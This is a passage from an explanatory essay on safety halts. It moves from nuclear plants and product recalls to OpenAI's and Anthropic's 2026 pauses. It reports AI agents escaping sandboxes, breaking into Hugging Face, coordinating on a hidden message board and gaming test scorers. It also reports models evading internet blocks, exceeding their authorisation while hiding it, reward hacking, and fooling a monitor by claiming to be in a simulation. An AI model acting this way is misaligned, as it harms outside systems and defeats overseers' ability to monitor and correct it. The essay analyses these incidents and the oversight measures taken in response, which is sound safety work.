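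Safety at the sold reactors did not get worse and may have improved. They had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes that indicated a malfunction, and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity. Hausman's explanation is that a regulated utility could recover most of its costs from customers, while an independent owner lost large profits whenever a reactor stood idle and so had more reason to maintain the equipment well.

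Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, rechecked the result for unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered errors in data and method, they found a much smaller effect, and it was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to their criticisms. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their result at most removes the evidence of an improvement and does not support the fear that the sales made reactors more dangerous.

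A better objection is that most of Hausman's indicators record faults that are quickly noticed. Some of those faults interrupt production, so an owner who wants to keep a reactor running has a reason to prevent them. But the same owner has a reason to delay when safety requires shutting down a reactor that appears to be working well, as at Davis-Besse. A company could therefore do well on Hausman's measures and still be slow to stop for a hidden danger.

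Hausman acknowledges that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. She also thinks her result depends on a strict regulator with the power to close unsafe plants, since an owner's liability for a catastrophe is limited. And it might not hold for a plant that is about to close for good, because its owner has little future profit to protect.

### Why investors may punish an early recall

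A product recall resembles a halt because the company stops selling a product and pays to fix or replace those it has already sold. Economists use event studies to measure how investors react to a recall. They use the wider market's movement to estimate how the company's share price would have moved around the day of the announcement without the news, and treat the difference between the actual and estimated movements as the effect of the news.

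In *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) used this method to study American recalls of consumer products between 1996 and 2007. Companies that responded proactively to safety complaints lost more market value than those that were more passive, whatever the type of company or product. The researchers suggest that investors took quick action as a sign that the problem was serious and the company had no choice.

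An invented example shows how this could happen even when an early recall is the best decision for shareholders. Suppose investors know a company has received complaints about a product defect, and they think there is a 10% chance that it is serious. A serious defect will cost the company $1.5 billion if it recalls the product early and $2 billion if it waits, while a minor one will cost $100 million either way. Companies recall early in 80% of serious cases and 20% of minor ones.

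```
chance that the defect is serious, given an early recall
  = (10% × 80%) / (10% × 80% + 90% × 20%) ≈ 31%

expected cost before the company decides
  = 10% × (80% × $1,500m + 20% × $2,000m) + 90% × $100m = $250m

expected cost after it recalls early
  = 31% × $1,500m + 69% × $100m ≈ $530m
```

The company's value falls by about $280 million when it announces the recall. If the defect is serious, though, recalling early saves it $500 million. The share price falls because investors learn something bad about the product, and the company would have borne most of that loss anyway. An event study measures the effect of the bad news and the effect of the decision together, so Chen, Ganesan and Liu's result does not prove that acting early reduces a company's value.

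Managers may still be afraid to act early, especially if their pay depends on this year's share price. A rule set in advance could reduce the penalty. If every company had to issue a recall immediately after complaints like these, investors would learn nothing new from an early recall about how serious the defect was, and the share price in the example would not move. A stopping rule tied to a bad test result would help less, because investors would still react to the result.

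Share prices show a different pattern over a longer period. Liu, Shankar and Yun (2017), in *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls*, examined 280 car recalls from 2005 to 2015, tracking portfolios of the companies' shares as well as the immediate reaction. Companies that started a recall voluntarily did better for their shareholders in the long term, according to *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, a summary by the Marketing Science Institute. But better-run companies may be more likely both to recall voluntarily and to prosper, so the recall itself may not be the cause.

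Investors can also punish delay. Vath (2017), in *Moore School research finds more severe product issues typically delay recalls*, reports that Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues (2017) studied car recalls for about four years and found that a company's shares fell further the longer it took to issue one. This is compatible with the apparently contrary finding of Chen, Ganesan and Liu if investors' reaction depends on what they already know. A recall is mostly bad news to investors who know little about the defect. Once they know it is serious, they learn little from a recall, and further delay adds to the injuries and lawsuits they expect.

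### Waiting for a rival to go first

Eilert and colleagues found that carmakers took longest to recall cars with the most dangerous faults, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. More reputable brands acted faster. Jayachandran gave Vath two possible reasons for the delay. Serious faults need more investigation before a company can be sure of the cause and the repair. That is a legitimate reason to take longer, and it also applied to the Comet. Information may also move slowly inside the company because "nobody wants to really own up to the problem". The researchers could measure the delay but not how much of it each reason explained.

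Managers may also suppress voluntary recalls because they fear looking incompetent and damaging their job prospects, according to a review of recall research by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024). A recall that a regulator forces does not reflect on their judgment in the same way. This would give managers a reason to prefer a forced halt even when a voluntary one would be cheaper for the company.

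*The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing* (Xie, 2018) found that carmakers delayed large safety recalls while they refinanced long-term debt that was about to mature. Announcing a major defect before refinancing would presumably have meant borrowing on worse terms. Xie concluded that differences in when the companies learned about the defects did not explain the pattern.

How soon a company recalls a product may also depend on when in the product's life it finds the defect. *Before It's Too Late* combines a mathematical model of a profit-maximising manufacturer with data from the car industry. In the model, the manufacturer will consider delaying a recall when it notices the defect early, because most of the product's sales still lie ahead and it has more to lose from bad publicity. A recall at that stage would also protect the most future customers.

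*Hiding in the Herd* provides evidence that carmakers' recalls come in clusters, with one company's recall prompting others from its competitors soon afterwards. How much the stock market penalizes a company depends on its place in the cluster. Roddel (2021), writing for the University of Notre Dame, where one of the researchers works, reports that companies time their recalls, consciously or not, to keep that penalty small, and that this causes unnecessary delays. If a company attracts less attention by following than by leading, it has a reason to delay a recall for a known defect until a competitor announces one.

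These findings concern rivalry between companies that already have a product on sale. They don't measure what happens when companies race to be first with a new product, where the leader may fall behind if it halts. But they suggest that the first halt is the hardest to get, and that once one company stops, several others may quickly follow.

### The halts nobody recorded

Nearly all the research on injuries concerns fairly common harms such as sprains, cuts and falls, and it is uncertain how well the results apply to catastrophes. Researchers have little choice, as the formula from the drug trials shows. Suppose that two groups of companies are the same size, and that the group under more financial pressure has 10% more disasters. To get a gap of two standard errors, researchers would need

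```
(924 − 840) / √(924 + 840) = 84 / 42 = 2
```

or 1,764 disasters in all. No industry has had anything like that many accidents on the scale of Macondo. If pressure raised the risk of a catastrophe by 10%, or even by 50%, the statistics would probably not reveal it.

Successful halts are even harder to study, because they don't appear in injury records or accident investigations. They appear in a company's accounts only as lower output. Similarly, recall studies include only companies that eventually issued a recall, so they miss companies that stopped earlier, by finding a fault before launch and delaying until they had fixed it.

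Safety halts could account for part of Caskey and Ozel's result. A company that stops work because of a hazard is likely to have fewer injuries, but it also loses output and so is more likely to miss its earnings forecast. Including it among the companies that missed their forecasts would make those that just met theirs look worse by comparison. This would still be an effect of commercial pressure if some of those that just met their forecasts did so by not stopping work, but it is impossible to tell from injury records how many of them faced a hazard that called for a halt.

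To find out, researchers would need to know about the halts that managers rejected as well as those they ordered. California's refinery rule requires employers to document both. With enough of these records, researchers could compare what happened at units that managers shut down with what happened at similar units where managers rejected a recommendation to shut down.

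## OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its AI development twice in 2026 and abandoned a new model shortly before its planned release. The first pause began only after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. The halts were voluntary, as no regulator ordered them. Companies seldom leave a public record of a safety halt, but OpenAI published dates, reasons and some figures for how researchers used its computers during the first pause.

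### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The models worked as agents, writing code and using software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI ran the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. It tested the models without many of the safeguards it applies to its products.

The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks kept trying. They escaped from the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model mainly responsible was one OpenAI had built for internal research and did not intend to release.

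The agents shared what they found on an improvised message board. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board, and that 700 of those agents joined the attack. The agents spent most of their effort trying to fool the software that scored the test. They had worked out within hours how to get correct answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way.

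Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network prompted an investigation, and by 20 July staff had traced the break-in to OpenAI's own models. OpenAI admitted this publicly on 21 July.

An OpenAI team had seen warning signs eight weeks earlier, in late May, when it noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they should have been offline. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal software service. Security staff closed the holes they knew about and rebuilt the service by 8 July, and the hacking tests restarted. The managers handling the problem did not know about the message board. By 8 July the agents had set up a new one and were back on the internet.

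Like BOAC when it returned the Comet to service, OpenAI repaired the faults it had found and restarted before it understood what had happened. But OpenAI could have found the explanation much more easily than BOAC, because it already had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It had not applied that software to these tests. OpenAI later estimated that its improved version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

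### What stopped and what went on

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran agents' code during training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. On 18 August OpenAI described the wider halt in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

| Work | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Stopped after the incident, then resumed case by case |
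| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stopped for two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Work on Astra, an upcoming model, and other hacking-related research | Many projects still paused on 18 August until they met a stricter security standard |
| Smaller-scale training and evaluation | Continued |
| Other research and customer products | Continued |

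The last row comes from *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), which also notes that OpenAI had never paused development over safety before.

Reinforcement learning was a sensible stage to pause, because it gives agents opportunities to escape and may have taught them to try. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports evidence that training had inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the break-in. During one training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the break-in, agents probed their surroundings more and more often and were sometimes rewarded for it.

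OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, test them against attack and extend its monitoring. Before the largest run could restart, smaller runs and evaluations also had to show how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked, and provide more evidence of alignment. This was a better restart condition than BOAC's list of repairs because it required new evidence. But OpenAI did not publish what would count as a pass, so it could decide for itself when the evidence was good enough.

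On 26 August OpenAI wrote that the run was still on hold, and on 28 August it restarted the run. If the hold began on 20 July, it lasted 39 days. The company announced the restart on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), explaining that new safety and security requirements were now in place. It gave test results for Astra but did not identify the results that had cleared the larger run. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

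OpenAI described the cost of all this as "great" but did not quantify the delays. Its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce output. Unlike the pause, this expense is ongoing. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

### Thirty minutes to prove an alarm false

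OpenAI also adopted a rule for halting a single run. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

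OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. A similar rule might not have saved the crew at Macondo, because they sincerely believed in the bladder effect and could have cited that explanation to clear the alarm. How well OpenAI's rule works will depend on what its staff accept as conclusive, perhaps in the middle of the night with an expensive run on hold.

It may also be too slow. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity, so almost an hour could pass before anyone has to stop the run. That would have been soon enough in July, when the attack built up over several days. Faster models could do more damage in an hour, and OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to stop a run automatically.

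In August the monitoring covered models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, whenever they were trained or evaluated with tools. For Astra, it covered every use with tools. By November OpenAI had extended it to all internal uses with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

### Reaching the "Critical" level

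OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, names Critical as the top level of dangerous capability. A model reaches it in cybersecurity by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only the goal.

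On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI restricted Astra on preliminary evidence, before the model was known to have harmed anyone. It treated its own uncertainty as reason enough to act, whereas NRC staff at Davis-Besse had wanted proof of danger before ordering a shutdown.

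Accounts differ on what the framework required next. According to Axios, OpenAI had to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Forlini describes a stricter commitment, to pause development while the company worked out further protections. OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security standard and let the rest continue. That satisfies the commitment Axios describes, but it satisfies the stricter one only if OpenAI was allowed to approve Astra's development one project at a time.

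On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. In the same announcement it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. The model went on sale as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

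OpenAI had set the threshold, chosen the safeguards and decided that they were good enough. It was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were reaching levels that were hypothetical then (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). The new version may well be stricter, but outsiders have less reason to rely on a company's promise to follow a rule if the company can revise that rule just as it begins to constrain its work.

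One test that OpenAI cited before the release imitated the Hugging Face incident by giving models the hardest hacking tasks, along with decoys that they could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the decoys in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. Before the end of September, however, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) quotes examples such as creating fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation, so the results may not show how it behaves elsewhere. They do show that a model can pass a test based on a past incident and still do badly on one that its developer did not design.

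### Where the computing power went

The August restrictions made a large difference to Astra and almost none to the total amount of training. *Research acceleration* (2026), another OpenAI publication, includes figures for the reinforcement learning work it analysed. In the week after 7 August, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. If *A* is the amount Astra had before and *B* is the amount the other models had, then

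```
0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A,   so B ≈ 2.9 × A
net fall  = 0.15 × 0.592 × A ≈ 0.09 × A
          ≈ 2% of the total, A + B
```

Researchers had mostly switched the machines to other work. OpenAI also reports that researchers who ran experiments in August ran more per person than in any month since its records began in January 2025.

Whether this makes the halt performative depends on the danger it was meant to reduce. Astra's hacking ability was dangerous in poorly secured environments, and the restrictions kept it out of them whether or not other models used the spare machines. But work on other models was also risky, since neither of the models that broke into Hugging Face was Astra, although OpenAI was monitoring much more of that work by the time of the halt. If the aim was to slow AI progress, as the title *Pacing model development* implies, a 2% cut for a week had almost no effect.

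The July pause had a larger effect. OpenAI reports that the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply after it shut down the training service on 20 July. Between then and 6 August, most of the computing power used by Astra-class models went to testing security and safety improvements. Mia Glaese, who leads alignment at OpenAI, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", as Forkast reported.

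OpenAI also lost less from the August halt because it switched to other models. It could reassign its computers within days, whereas BP could not have used the Macondo drilling rig for anything else during a halt. This flexibility makes an AI company more willing to halt one model, but it also means that outsiders need figures for total computing use, as well as for the halted project, to know how much a pause has slowed the company. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing figures that made its own pause look less impressive.

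### The second pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, a research model in training got round OpenAI's block on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

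Detection had improved greatly since July, when OpenAI took days to notice a far more serious escape. The main problem now was the delay in stopping the run. If this was a top-priority alert, staff should have paused the run within half an hour unless they could show that the alarm was false, and they missed that limit by about two hours.

OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September. It covered training, evaluation and any use of the most capable models with tools, which made it broader than the two-week pause in July. The announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, but in its incident report OpenAI attributes the pause to the escape of 20 September.

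Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Outsiders cannot check whether a company is confident. The incident report gave more specific conditions, saying that OpenAI would first confirm that its repairs worked and complete more tests in which attackers tried to defeat its defences. It would also abandon the run that had escaped and train that model again from scratch.

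For those tests, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its defences and resumed training on 1 October, six days after announcing the pause (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). Searching for unknown faults is a much better basis for a restart than repairing only the fault that caused the last escape, though agents that find no way out may still have missed one.

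In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads (OpenAI, *Safety* news page). The company also said it could now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a report in 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If someone gives the order, this would fix the fault that let the September run continue.

### Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra

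On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other tested whether it reported its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

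Those two faults are especially worrying together because a model that exceeds its instructions and hides that it did so is hard to correct. Both appeared before release, when OpenAI could act without waiting for an accident.

The decision was expensive and badly timed, coming the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected people to dismiss the decision as a publicity stunt but thought it unlikely to be one, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The research on how investors react to early product recalls supports Jackson's view.

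OpenAI halted only the release. It said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the faults, so the halt protected customers but did not remove the risks of developing the model inside the company.

### A good sign or a late reaction

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the August pause as a possible template for handling safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports her argument that pacing AI development does not require a fixed delay. She said companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether voluntarily or because they are required to. By that standard, the main pause could have been long enough even though it lasted only two weeks. But a model escaped again on 20 September, which suggests that OpenAI had not spent enough time on its defences.

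Critics pointed out that OpenAI acted only after things had gone wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* asked whether the company had caught the problem "in time, or too late", since its agents had escaped from test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks. The July pause was late, because it began about a week after the worst of the attack and eight weeks after the first warning. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals. The people who could have stopped the tests did not know what the team had seen in May, so the delay looks more like a failure to pass on a warning than a decision to ignore one.

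OpenAI acted much earlier when it restricted Astra and when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. In both cases it acted on test results before it knew of any harm from the model. The Hugging Face incident had probably made managers more willing to act on those results, much as the run of deaths at Rustenburg made it easier for Carroll to stop the mine.

Critics also complained about disclosure. In July AI executives publicly demanded more details of the break-in, and Brockman avoided journalists' questions about it, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's record on speed is mixed:

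| Event | Date | When OpenAI made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in traced to OpenAI's models | 20 July | 21 July | 1 day |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | After the 20 July shutdown | 18 August | Up to 4 weeks |
| Astra possibly Critical | 7 August | 7 August | None |
| Largest run restarted | 28 August | 1 September | 4 days |
| Training resumed after the second pause | 1 October | 23 October | 22 days |

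OpenAI admitted to the break-in soon after learning of it, but took another five weeks to publish its full report. It was slower to tell Australian government officials, who learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on a health statistics website in June. OpenAI also announced pauses and restarts late, and outsiders cannot check a halt while it is happening if they learn its dates afterwards. The public heard about the two-week pause only once it was over, and for three weeks in October people had no way of knowing that training had resumed.

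Even so, OpenAI's promises to halt are more credible than they were at the start of 2026. It had committed in writing to hold back a model at the Critical level, and it did at least part of what it had promised, at some loss to itself and while preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out its safeguards from training to release, and the company has begun to admit outside assessors. But OpenAI still decides whether a model has reached a threshold and when the danger has passed. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a genuine effort and that more of its researchers would have left if it had not paused. He expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

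That pressure was considerable in August because OpenAI was pausing alone. Days earlier, Anthropic, its closest rival, had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

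## Anthropic's pause pledge and its pauses in 2026

Anthropic made its strongest promise to pause in September 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The company had already given up that promise when it said in August 2026 that it did not need to pause.

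### The promise of 2023

The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, in level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk that someone could deliberately cause a catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would also reach level 3 if it completed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help.

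Each level required one set of safeguards for training a model and another for releasing it. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to make the model's weights secure enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them. Before Anthropic released the model, experts had to test it thoroughly and find no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards. Scaling covered better algorithms as well as more computing power, so the promise applied to almost any work that makes models more capable.

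The pledge was close to the stopping rules that drug trials use. A test result triggered the halt, the missing safeguard determined its scope, and work could resume once the safeguard was in place. Anthropic would also assess a model's risk without counting what other companies' models could already do, which ruled out one excuse for continuing. It reasoned that if a rival's model poses a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." The main weakness was that Anthropic ran the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the policy.

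### What version 3 changed

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, rules for publishing risk reports and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* (2026), the company will now delay a dangerous model only until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

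According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company's reason was that pausing is pointless while everybody else is "blazing ahead". The argument has some force, because a careless rival could take the customers of a company that stops. But the new condition releases Anthropic from its promise when the race is close, which is when the pressure to carry on is strongest. Amodei wrote in November that American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right, Anthropic may seldom have a lead that it considers significant.

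In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his discussion of the change, Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argued that companies' commitments can influence policy without being ironclad, because governments find it easier to require a precaution that many developers already take. The record supports this. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. But his argument is a reason to publish a policy, and it doesn't show whether Anthropic will pause.

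Mowshowitz made that objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent". He accepted that Anthropic had reserved the right to change its policy, and he preferred that it retreat openly rather than pretend otherwise. But he thought the company had lost something valuable, since by its own account even promises that weren't strictly binding had improved safety when it treated breaking them as a serious matter.

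Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times between April and July, compared with three times in the 29 months before version 3, according to the changelog in version 3.4 (2026). Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes the policy as voluntary and names a separate framework that the company uses to comply with the law. The main penalty for breaking or weakening the policy is therefore damage to Anthropic's reputation.

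### The halts of 2026

Anthropic nevertheless halted parts of its work several times in 2026. On 31 August, it described most of these halts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and attributed none of them to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Halt | Trigger | Scope | Length | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February rollback | Signs of cheating | One reinforcement learning run | Three days of training discarded | An earlier copy of the model and changed training tasks |
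| April freeze | Faulty training tasks outpacing reviewers | Changes to training tasks | About a month | New certification for every repaired task |
| Spring security drive | Exposure growing faster than defences | Most new product features and some research | Early April to early summer for most teams | Exit criteria for each team |
| Hacking tests | Signs that Claude had reached the internet | All hacking tests at first | From 23 July, ending by 31 August | New monitoring and isolation, and rules for outside testers |
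| Risky reinforcement learning | The same incidents | Higher-risk tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | New monitoring or a manual review |
| Next model's pretraining | A decision to require a higher standard | One pretraining run | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | The company's satisfaction with its progress |

### Three days undone and a month's freeze

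If the scoring of a reinforcement learning task has a loophole, the model can earn rewards by cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking, and a model that learns to do it may cheat in other work too.

In February, staff noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Staff returned to a copy of the model saved before it picked up these habits, changed the tasks and resumed training. The halt set training back three days and was among the most timely, because it came while the model was still learning to cheat. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had not detected reward hacking until late in training.

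By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It also discovered that it had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning in some runs, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it froze all changes to the tasks used in its main training runs for about a month, without halting training as a whole, and rebuilt the system behind the tasks. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the tasks for faults and put them back only after repairs.

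To find out what faulty tasks can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real faulty tasks that invited cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy an automatic grader. None of the released Anthropic models tested behaved as badly. These results are good evidence that the faults were worth stopping for, but weaker evidence of how much the freeze helped, because the experimental model trained on a concentrated set of faulty tasks, whereas such tasks were a minority in normal training.

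The burden of proof also weakened in practice. A flag was supposed to keep a task out of training until someone fixed the task, but Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms. The crew at Macondo explained away a pressure reading in much the same way. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

The security drive began in early April, before Anthropic knew of any break-in by its models. Its security team had concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, whereas the June 2007 halt at Rustenburg gave each shaft five to seven days. But Anthropic has not published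 the criteria, and the teams' absence slowed new features more than new models.

### Stopping the hacking tests

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for anything similar. It found signs that its model Claude had reached the internet, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. After a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company, the test machines had live internet access, although Claude's instructions said they did not. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real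 company and carried on.

Anthropic stopped the tests within a day of starting to check its records, but this was months after the first incident. The three incidents dated back to April, and in August, staff gathering records for METR found a fourth from January. Evidence of a break-in had therefore been in the company's files for about six months when the tests stopped. OpenAI took eight weeks to pause after its first warning signs, but one of its teams had seen those signs, whereas apparently nobody at Anthropic had noticed the evidence in its files. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, after the tests were over.

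Before restarting its internal tests, Anthropic built software that detects an attempt to escape, blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers had to agree to check before every test that their machines were sealed. They also had to confirm that each task had a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for a way round it.

The tests resumed before Anthropic had finished working out why Claude had behaved as it did. BOAC had taken a similar risk with the Comet, but Anthropic had a better reason to go ahead, because a sealed test machine protects outsiders whatever caused the model's behavior, as long as the seal holds.

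In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. In a later assessment, it withdrew its strong claims about what Claude had believed and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers recreated the software library incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the real Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

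### What the public heard in August

In mid-August, Anthropic held that it did not need to pause as long as it followed its safeguards. On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks and that some were still on hold. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments.

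Much of this work was therefore probably on hold while Anthropic was saying that it saw no need for a pause. That statement is consistent with the hold if it referred to a general halt to development, but nobody outside the company could have inferred the hold from it. OpenAI had also revealed its two-week pause only after it ended.

Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited both companies' pauses to the open letter in which AI employees had called for slower development. One of them, Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, added, "Next time let's do it proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events."

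### The delay announced on 30 November

Anthropic's next halt came closer to what Amodei had called for in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, the company had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time.

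The delay covers one pretraining run, and smaller-scale research continues. *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (EconoTimes, 2026) confirms that the delay does not extend to all research and development. Customers can still use the current models, but *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up.

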